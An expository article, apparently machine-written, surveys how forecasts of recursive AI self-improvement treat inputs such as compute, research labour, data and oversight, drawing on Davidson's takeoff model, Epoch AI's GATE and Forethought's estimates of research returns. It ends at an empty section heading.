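# Which inputs limit recursive self-improvement in AI forecasts

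## The feedback loop and its inputs

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Many forecasters describe a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability, but they disagree widely about how long it would last. AI research needs inputs such as people, chips, data, electricity and money, as well as ideas, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which of these will grow as AI improves.

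### From Good's argument to today's laboratories

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century.

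This reasoning has a single input, skill at design. Whether it holds depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made that the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended partly on neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the promptly released neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warns that he is not arguing by analogy, but the arithmetic carries over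 to AI, where crossing the threshold for self-sustaining growth does not determine how long each round of improvement takes.

Parts of the loop now run every day, though people still choose most of the problems to work on. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic report that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on this task. The company cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting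 code had.

Favaro and Clark reserve the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. A wider definition that includes partial automation suits forecasting better, because partial automation already changes the speed of research. It also fits the published work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal scores each improvement while people audit the outcome. The improvements were strongest where a strict check existed, such as a proof checker.

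### What AI research uses

Each turn of the loop begins when researchers find better algorithms. These raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Raising effective compute yields more capable AI, which does more of the next round of research.

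Human researchers are the oldest input. They write code, run experiments and decide what is worth trying. That decision takes research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Anthropic says taste and judgment are where people have an advantage for now.

The feedback loop uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces the model that a company releases or uses. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute runs trained models, including those that do research, and is a fairly new input to research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. All three uses share the same stock of chips, so at any given moment a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips for testing their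 ideas.

Making and running chips requires factories, power stations, grid connections and the money to pay for them. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips among the things that could end up determining the pace. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors finance more of the laboratories' spending than customers do, so the supply of money depends on what investors expect AI to become.

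Data means the text, demonstrations and practice tasks a model learns from. In Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams, data and training compute both feed directly into capability. Some researchers, however, hold that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Oversight is the time and authority that people use to check AI work and decide whether it may proceed. It behaves like an economic input, though a less obvious one than the others, because it takes hours and a shortage of it delays everything downstream. At Anthropic, the flow of AI-written code has already made human code review a bottleneck, meaning an input whose slow growth limits output however fast the other inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues discuss political and regulatory barriers but don't include them in their equations.

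### Responsive, scheduled, fixed and omitted

A forecaster can do four things with any of these inputs.

An input is responsive if it grows as AI becomes more capable. In the GATE model from the research organisation Epoch AI, investment pays for more computation, which yields more capable AI, and the resulting automation leads to more investment. Treating chips or money as responsive adds feedback loops to the one that runs through research. Cunningham and colleagues show that such an economic loop could in principle sustain acceleration without better algorithms, if more capable AI raised output enough to pay for the additional chips and data required.

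A scheduled input follows a preset path. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A forecaster may extend that trend or assume that growth slows after some year. Either way, the path does not depend on what the AI in the forecast can do, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model changes how many chips or data centres the company gets.

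A fixed input is one that a forecast holds constant, usually on purpose. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden hold compute constant in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress. They call this conservative, and do it to isolate a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone. Fixing an input is a demanding test because any acceleration that remains can't come from growth in that input.

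Leaving an input out of a model is seldom neutral, because it usually amounts to assuming that the input keeps pace with the others. Suppose progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or a second input, and a model includes only research effort. The model will be correct while the second input is plentiful, but will overestimate progress once that input becomes the scarcer of the two.

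In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers the task of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test one improvement before moving on to the next. In the standard growth models, however, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell adds a missing input he calls parallelization technology, which is the tools for dividing research among many workers, coordinating them and recombining their results.

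The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research effort, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Forecasters who leave parallelization out are assuming the most favourable of these outcomes, most of them probably without noticing.

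Trammell thinks that raw research effort was usually scarcer than parallelization technology, so a model that omits the technology could fit history well and fail only when the number of AI researchers rises sharply. He does not claim that a shortage of parallelization technology will limit progress. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share logs without years of training, which may bring a large one-time gain in coordination. Hardly anyone has measured the relevant quantity.

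A formula can include an input and still rest on a similar assumption. Forecasters usually take capability to depend on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which new algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if training compute stays constant, capability eventually stops rising however much the algorithms improve. Forecasters using the usual formula would not foresee this, because training compute was always growing in the years their data covers. Cunningham and colleagues also offer the counterargument that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected such runs, and might look for a different kind if compute were constant.

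### The law of motion

To turn inputs into dates, a forecaster needs a rule for how research effort becomes progress. Many take it from growth economics, where Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models, one of them GATE, that convert research inputs into software progress with a growth model of this family. For AI the rule reads:

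dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. R is research effort, whether from people or machines. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive and effort stays constant, each further 1% gain in A takes longer than the last.

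Both exponents on the right-hand side, λ and 1−β, are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the others stay the same. In calculus notation, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y/∂log X, which equals the exponent when Y is a power of X.

Elasticities give an exact test for self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as chips and human staff, do not grow. If a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than one per cent, counting every route by which A affects dA/dt, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If the increase in dA/dt is exactly one per cent, growth is exponential, and if it is smaller, the growth rate falls.

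With a constant number of human researchers, feedback has only one route, with an elasticity of 1−β. This exceeds 1 only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries make further discoveries easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that put the elasticity well below 1, so a fixed human team's progress slows over time.

AI adds another route, since a higher A means more capable AI, and more capable AI means more research effort. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole route. If a one per cent rise in A ultimately raises R by s per cent, the total elasticity becomes (1−β) + λs, which exceeds 1 when λs > β. In the simplest case, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so s = 1 and the condition becomes λ > β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns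 to software research, and the dispute over a software intelligence explosion is largely about whether r exceeds 1.

Setting s to 1 is generous because A measures savings in training a model, not in running one. Cunningham and colleagues give savings in running a model a separate equation in an appendix. If research also needs experiments, s falls further.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let β = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and s = 1. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent, so each doubling takes slightly less time than the last. With λ = 0.4, the growth rate instead falls by about 7 per cent at each doubling. In the accelerating case, A becomes infinite under the equation after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling, or about seven and a half years if that doubling took six months. A forecaster can therefore be right that acceleration sustains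 itself without narrowing down the date much.

A condition that holds today may not hold next year, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If these programs already reach half of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress may speed up while AI improves the parts it is best at, then slow again to the pace of the parts it cannot yet improve.

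### Complements and ceilings

How much a slow-growing input holds back the rest depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other; when it is above 1, they are substitutes. For the economy as a whole, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, contrast AI, which grows at the speed of computer science, with physical capital and labour, which do not.

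Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the simplest case. If a share p of a job speeds up by a factor f and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−p) + p/f). If AI takes over work that used to fill 90 per cent of a research project's time, and does it ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI needs no time at all, the speedup is only 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Automating 99 per cent raises this limit to 100.

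Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in a whole economy likewise accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of such weak links. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people working with AI agents, where the part that resists speeding up is the share of decisions outside the agent's prior knowledge. Choosing p is difficult for forecasters because raising it from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies the maximum speed by five, and nobody can measure the human share of AI research that precisely.

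Favaro and Clark write that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, their evidence implies compounding acceleration, since each researcher would steer far more work than before. Amdahl's law supports some acceleration, but limits it to 20 times if people keep a constant 5 per cent of the work. Compounding requires the human share to keep shrinking, so it still matters whether AI acquires taste. They think taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

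In Amdahl's law nothing can stand in for the slow part. Economists allow for partial replacement with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research with two inputs, compute K and research labour L, at equal weights:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, with σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative and K stays at its present level of 1, then as L grows without limit, the labour term L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Adding AI researchers cannot raise the pace of progress above that value. The table evaluates the formula at three values of ρ. The middle one, −0.155, is the median in the AI Futures Model, a forecast from December 2025.

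| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 (σ about 0.71) | ρ = −0.155 (σ about 0.87) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 13 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 43 | 1,000 |
| unlimited | 5.7 | 88 | no limit |

At ten times today's labour the three columns barely differ, so a laboratory would struggle to tell from its own output which one describes it. In July 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a staff member's guess that total research progress will double once individual researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. For that productivity gain, the formula gives a speedup of 1.9 with ρ = 0 and 1.7 with ρ = −0.4. The guess fits either column, yet at a million times today's labour the ρ = 0 column predicts a pace nearly 180 times that of the ρ = −0.4 column.

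The lowest ceiling in the table, 5.7, relies on a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought objects that economists estimate ρ from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many powers of ten. It adds that the estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. It also notes that estimates over longer periods come out closer to ρ = 0, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around whatever is abundant. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 5.7, but they apply equally to 88, because both numbers come from extrapolating the same formula equally far beyond any data.

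Forethought's most interesting objection is that the input to count is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the informative experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of these. Forethought replies that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of computation, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is evidence against the strong form of the sceptic's claim, though laboratories were also adding researchers and chips over the same decade.

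Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case an explosion could get well under way before compute held it back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat an explosion as possible only if compute and labour are sufficiently substitutable, but their attempt to measure σ from the laboratories' spending was inconclusive.

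## Davidson's takeoff model and GATE: chips and investment respond to AI

The ceilings on a software explosion come from holding compute constant. AI could also help to design chips, build factories and enlarge the economy that pays for both. Tom Davidson modelled these effects in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and Epoch AI followed in 2025 with GATE. Both models assume that some amount of effective compute is enough to train AI that can do all the work in question. The forecast then depends on how far that amount exceeds the largest current training run and how fast the largest run grows.

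### Davidson's model

Davidson measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. His median guess is that training AI to perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional would have taken 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times less. He takes the guess from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which compares AI training with the computation that brains and evolution performed.

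Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of the people doing those tasks. AI that reached the 20 per cent threshold would add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

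Davidson's best guess is that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he finds anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. One piece of evidence is that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. He guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20 to 100 per cent, which would make the gap nearly 100,000 times. He also gets a gap of about 100 times by extrapolating from the correlation between brain size and IQ, which he admits is heroic. He concedes, too, that the brain comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. A very limited system might automate many tasks long before any system could do the rest.

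The largest training run can grow through better algorithms, more computation per dollar, and more spending. Davidson fits a growth model to past research spending and finds that each doubling of cumulative research yields roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. This second figure is r, the returns to software research, and it is slightly above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration before accounting for experiments.

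In Davidson's model, spending grows faster after "wake up", when AI can readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. From then on, the labour and equipment in hardware research grow by 17 per cent a year instead of 4, and the labour in software research by 25 per cent instead of 20. World spending on computation for AI doubles about every three years. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a cap. Investment therefore responds only partly to AI's ability, which determines when the faster growth begins but has little effect on its rate, except that faster economic growth raises spending on training. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" because he does not model anyone's reasons for investing.

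The rest of the feedback comes from automation. Davidson splits production and research into tasks and combines them with a CES formula, using ρ = −0.5. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half and double the work done there, so output at least doubles. Even with unlimited AI on the automated half, output rises at most eightfold. For an automated share x, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x) and, at this ρ, at most 1/(1−x)^3. Automating 20 per cent of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75 per cent multiplies it by 4 to 64.

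In the full model, a fixed share of tasks can also be done only by machines, not by people or AI. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional machines would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold.

| Version of Davidson's model | Time from 20 to 100 per cent |
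|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 years |

The simulations give a faster takeoff than the best-guess run, partly because some of them assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The middle 80 per cent of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. After allowing for delays in using AI and for sudden jumps in ability, Davidson keeps the median at three years but gives a 10 per cent chance of more than 20. He expects AI to go from full automation to superintelligence in less than a year.

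To find out which assumptions mattered, Davidson moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap between 20 and 100 per cent, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. When he reran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

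For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower. It also brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of ability.

### GATE, where the economy pays for compute

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, in which an imaginary planner runs the world economy in yearly steps to maximise the value of consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. Using more chips for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and using more to run AI adds "digital workers" for those tasks. Their work adds to output, which can pay for more chips. Investment is fully responsive because the planner invests more whenever future automation is worth more than present consumption.

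The default training requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, again from Cotra. AI does 10 per cent of tasks at the start, and the share begins to rise once effective compute reaches about a millionth of the requirement.

GATE does not model AI researchers. Algorithmic efficiency grows with research spending, whether the money goes to people or machines, so better AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. This effect is weak at the default settings. The exponent on software research spending is 0.14, so ten times the budget speeds up algorithmic progress by only 38 per cent. Much of the feedback therefore has to come from buying more chips.

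Buying them quickly is expensive. If yearly purchases equal a fraction x of the existing stock, GATE multiplies the cost per unit of computation by

((ax + 1)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where a is two years and the exponent χ (chi) is 4. Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the price without frictions. Adding as much as already exists costs 10 times that price, and adding twice as much costs 39 times. Epoch AI chose two years because a study of 635 chip factories found average times of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, from the start of construction to production. The exponent is a judgment that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital.

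This formula represents the wait for new chip factories as a monetary cost. In the model, a planner with enough money can therefore double the stock of chips in six months, even though a factory begun today could not produce any chips by then.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's planner may invest too much, because the planner counts every benefit of research while a real company captures only some of them. An optional setting corrects for this by dividing the perceived effect of research spending by eight. GATE also holds technology outside AI constant, which Epoch AI says may make its economic estimates too conservative.

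### Data, electricity, construction and oversight

| Input | Davidson's 2023 model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in chips | Scheduled after "wake up", with some response to economic growth | Responsive |
| Data | Omitted | Omitted |
| Electricity | No term of its own | Supply omitted; distant limit on waste heat |
| Construction time | Reflected in the growth rate of chip spending; delay before new chip designs reach production | Higher price for fast expansion |
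| Oversight | Omitted | Omitted, though users can cap training runs |

Davidson thinks that leaving out data could bias his takeoff forecast in either direction, depending on how quickly companies can collect or create it. He notes that the supply of high-quality data, unlike his other inputs, was not already doubling every one to three years. In the *GATE* paper, Epoch AI worries more about a bias towards early dates, especially for tasks that AI must learn from physical experience.

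GATE's heat limit assumes that computers can use at most 1 per cent of the energy that the Earth gives off. That allows 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, about twenty billion times the amount available for running AI at the start of the simulation. The limit is too high to affect a forecast for the 2030s, and shortages of power stations and grid connections would arise long before computing reached it. Epoch AI lists electricity supply and chip-making capacity among the constraints to add in later versions.

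Davidson based his three-year doubling of chip spending partly on the time needed to build a factory and on wartime munitions production. Yet in his simulations, one year before full automation, the median doubling time for computation per dollar is 0.3 years, or about four months. That is hard to believe for an industry that takes about two years to build a factory, even though existing factories can make some improved designs and he includes a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips.

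Davidson's Open Philanthropy report assumes no delay between developing AI and using it. He expects such delays to be short in AI research, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. His personal estimates add time for ordinary testing, but not for an unusual effort to slow down, such as a delay of more than six months out of caution. In GATE, the planner cannot spend output on checking AI's work. So neither model predicts what would happen if every step had to wait for human approval.

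### The same model with newer data

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With the newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The paper also reports that GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

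Davidson's report gives a median of 2043 across its simulations and 2044 for the best-guess run. He adds that letting AI think for longer, in place of some training, would make the best guess about five years earlier, which may explain the 2040 date.

Either way, newer data moved the date by roughly ten years without any change to the model's structure. One likely cause is that Davidson assumed algorithmic efficiency for this kind of AI doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He called the choice conservative and wrote that a more aggressive one would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Two years later, Epoch AI set GATE's initial doubling time to about one year.

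GATE's date of 2034 requires hardly any acceleration beyond recent trends. The *GATE* simulation starts in 2025 from a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its default settings let longer running time replace up to 2.5 powers of ten of training compute. That leaves a gap of about 8.3 powers of ten. If training compute keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, as it has since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling yearly, effective compute grows ninefold a year and closes the gap by late 2033. The 2034 date is therefore little evidence that AI will speed up its own development, because it follows mainly from the starting point, the recent trends and the assumed training requirement, with feedback perhaps helping to keep the trends going.

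Davidson's model and GATE both take their training requirement from Cotra, so their similar dates do not confirm each other. The newer data covered the growth of compute and algorithms, which people can measure, but did not test the training requirement, the parameter with the largest effect on takeoff in Davidson's model. In its own model, the AI Futures Project used an extrapolation of benchmark results instead of the brain comparison.

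### Three feedback loops and when they accelerate

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate odds for three feedback loops. AI finds better algorithms in the software loop, designs better chips in the chip technology loop, and works with robots to make more chips in the chip production loop. An explosion could come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or from all three. The odds in the table are Forethought's, and the room for growth and the delays come from GATE's default settings.

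| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Room for growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10,000-fold or 100,000-fold | Improvements apply to all existing chips |
| Chip technology | about 65% | 100,000-fold in computation per dollar | Only new chips benefit; about 30% of the stock wears out each year |
| Chip production | about 80% | Up to the heat limit, about twenty billion-fold in total computation, including gains from better chips | About two years to build a factory |

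Software has two figures because GATE's documentation gives one limit in a table and a different one in the text. Epoch AI calls this parameter highly speculative.

The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research yields five doublings in chip technology and 1.25 in software, which suggests why chip technology is more likely to sustain acceleration. Expanding chip production depends even less on discovery. Once machines can staff factories and build new ones, doubling the number of factories doubles the rate at which more can be built. A software explosion could therefore stall for lack of compute and resume a few years later, when new factories start producing chips.

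Forethought's odds drew on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that was still unpublished. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe two feedback loops among sectors that improve one another. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output finances more research. By their condition, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

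A simplified case with two sectors shows how the loops combine. Let AI account for a share a of research input in each sector, with S for software and H for hardware. Hold human labour and spending on chips constant, set σ to 1, and ignore delays. AI research effort then grows with the product S × H, because better algorithms get more work out of each chip and better hardware provides more computation for the same money. For growth to stay steady, each technology must grow at a·r times the rate of that product. Adding the two rates shows that steady growth is possible only if the two values of a·r sum to exactly 1. Progress accelerates if

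a_S·r_S + a_H·r_H > 1

Suppose r_S is 0.8, so that even fully automated software research would slow down by itself. If AI also does 5 per cent of hardware research, with Davidson's r_H of about 5, that adds 0.25 and raises the sum to 1.05. This small amount of automation is enough to cross the threshold of 1 because hardware research has high returns, although acceleration would be slow at first with a sum so close to 1. If spending on chips also rose with output, the economic loop would add another term.

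Davidson and colleagues obtain a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, their equations reach a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. A forecaster still has to estimate the speed of automation, which in Davidson's 2023 model depends heavily on the training requirement and the gap between 20 and 100 per cent, both largely guesses.

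## The software intelligence explosion: chips held fixed

Forethought published two forecasts in 2025 that begin on the day AI can do all of AI research, so they don't need to estimate the training requirement or the speed of automation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress would then keep speeding up without new chips. In August, Davidson and Houlden simulated how fast progress would be and when it would stop.

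Research labour is the only input that can grow in these forecasts. Chips are fixed, so more electricity or money would make no difference. The forecasts count data as part of software and set no separate limit on its supply. Davidson and Houlden also leave out oversight, assuming that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks. Fixing chips makes the forecasts more cautious, but leaving out data limits and oversight makes them more aggressive.

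### Why the threshold is r = 1

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double AI's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

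The returns to software research, written r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computation. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

In the simulation, research effort depends on labour, with weight α, and on compute for experiments, with weight 1−α. The returns to labour alone are then r = λα/β, and each doubling of software takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before.

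Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. With r = 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so all the doublings together take about 5.3 months. Software would become infinitely good in that time, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop it. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Software would still double six times in the first year, a 64-fold gain, so progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows down.

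A smaller β makes both cases more gradual. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, r = 1.2 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, and the whole series would take about 29 times as long as the first doubling.

### Estimating r

Forethought took its estimates of r from the research described in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. The estimate is 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

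Chess has by far the best data. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test every proposed change and measure how much each update improves its play, which gave Epoch AI a detailed record of both effort and progress. From this record, Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, slightly below the threshold, with a standard error of 0.15. It gives this estimate the most weight because each of the others compares a single average rate of improvement with the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson prefer computer vision because it is closer to modern AI. The estimate for that field is above the threshold, although the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4.

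The vision and reinforcement learning figures are also imperfect measures, because they describe savings in training compute and in training data, while the loop depends on how much research a given stock of chips can do. Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
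| Better training also produces more capable AI, which they value at twice as many doublings | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, for which they could find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple r, and neither has much data behind it. To estimate the value of greater ability, Davidson and Houlden used small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. In an appendix, they count only savings in running AI and get an r of 1 to 2, but they don't discount it for fixed chips. Applying the two hardware discounts from the table would lower that range to about 0.4 to 0.8. Their case for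 acceleration therefore depends heavily on treating greater ability as if it were extra copies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects that exchange. More copies of an AI can't do tasks beyond its ability, and an AI that can do more tasks on the same chips has less computing power for each. In his model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. He doesn't model shortages of compute for experiments or training.

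The discount for experiments is just as important. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weight, so if compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of the measured progress would be due to compute. That would cut r from 4 to 2, and the remaining adjustments would bring it to about 0.8. They reduce r by only a quarter, which keeps their median above 1, because they think the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and more compute has not allowed researchers to run more of those.

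Newer estimates show the same disagreement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. They calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting published papers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, and get a value slightly under 1.

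Ho and Whitfill then consider what happens when compute stops growing. They guess that about two-thirds of a laboratory's research spending goes to compute. If compute contributes to progress in proportion to its cost, labour contributes only a third, and every estimate of r must be divided by three, which brings them all below 1. They don't consider this conclusive, partly because laboratories also use ideas from academic research, which their payroll and compute bills don't include. Counting that research would probably raise r, since academic inputs have grown more slowly.

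### What produces the 60 per cent

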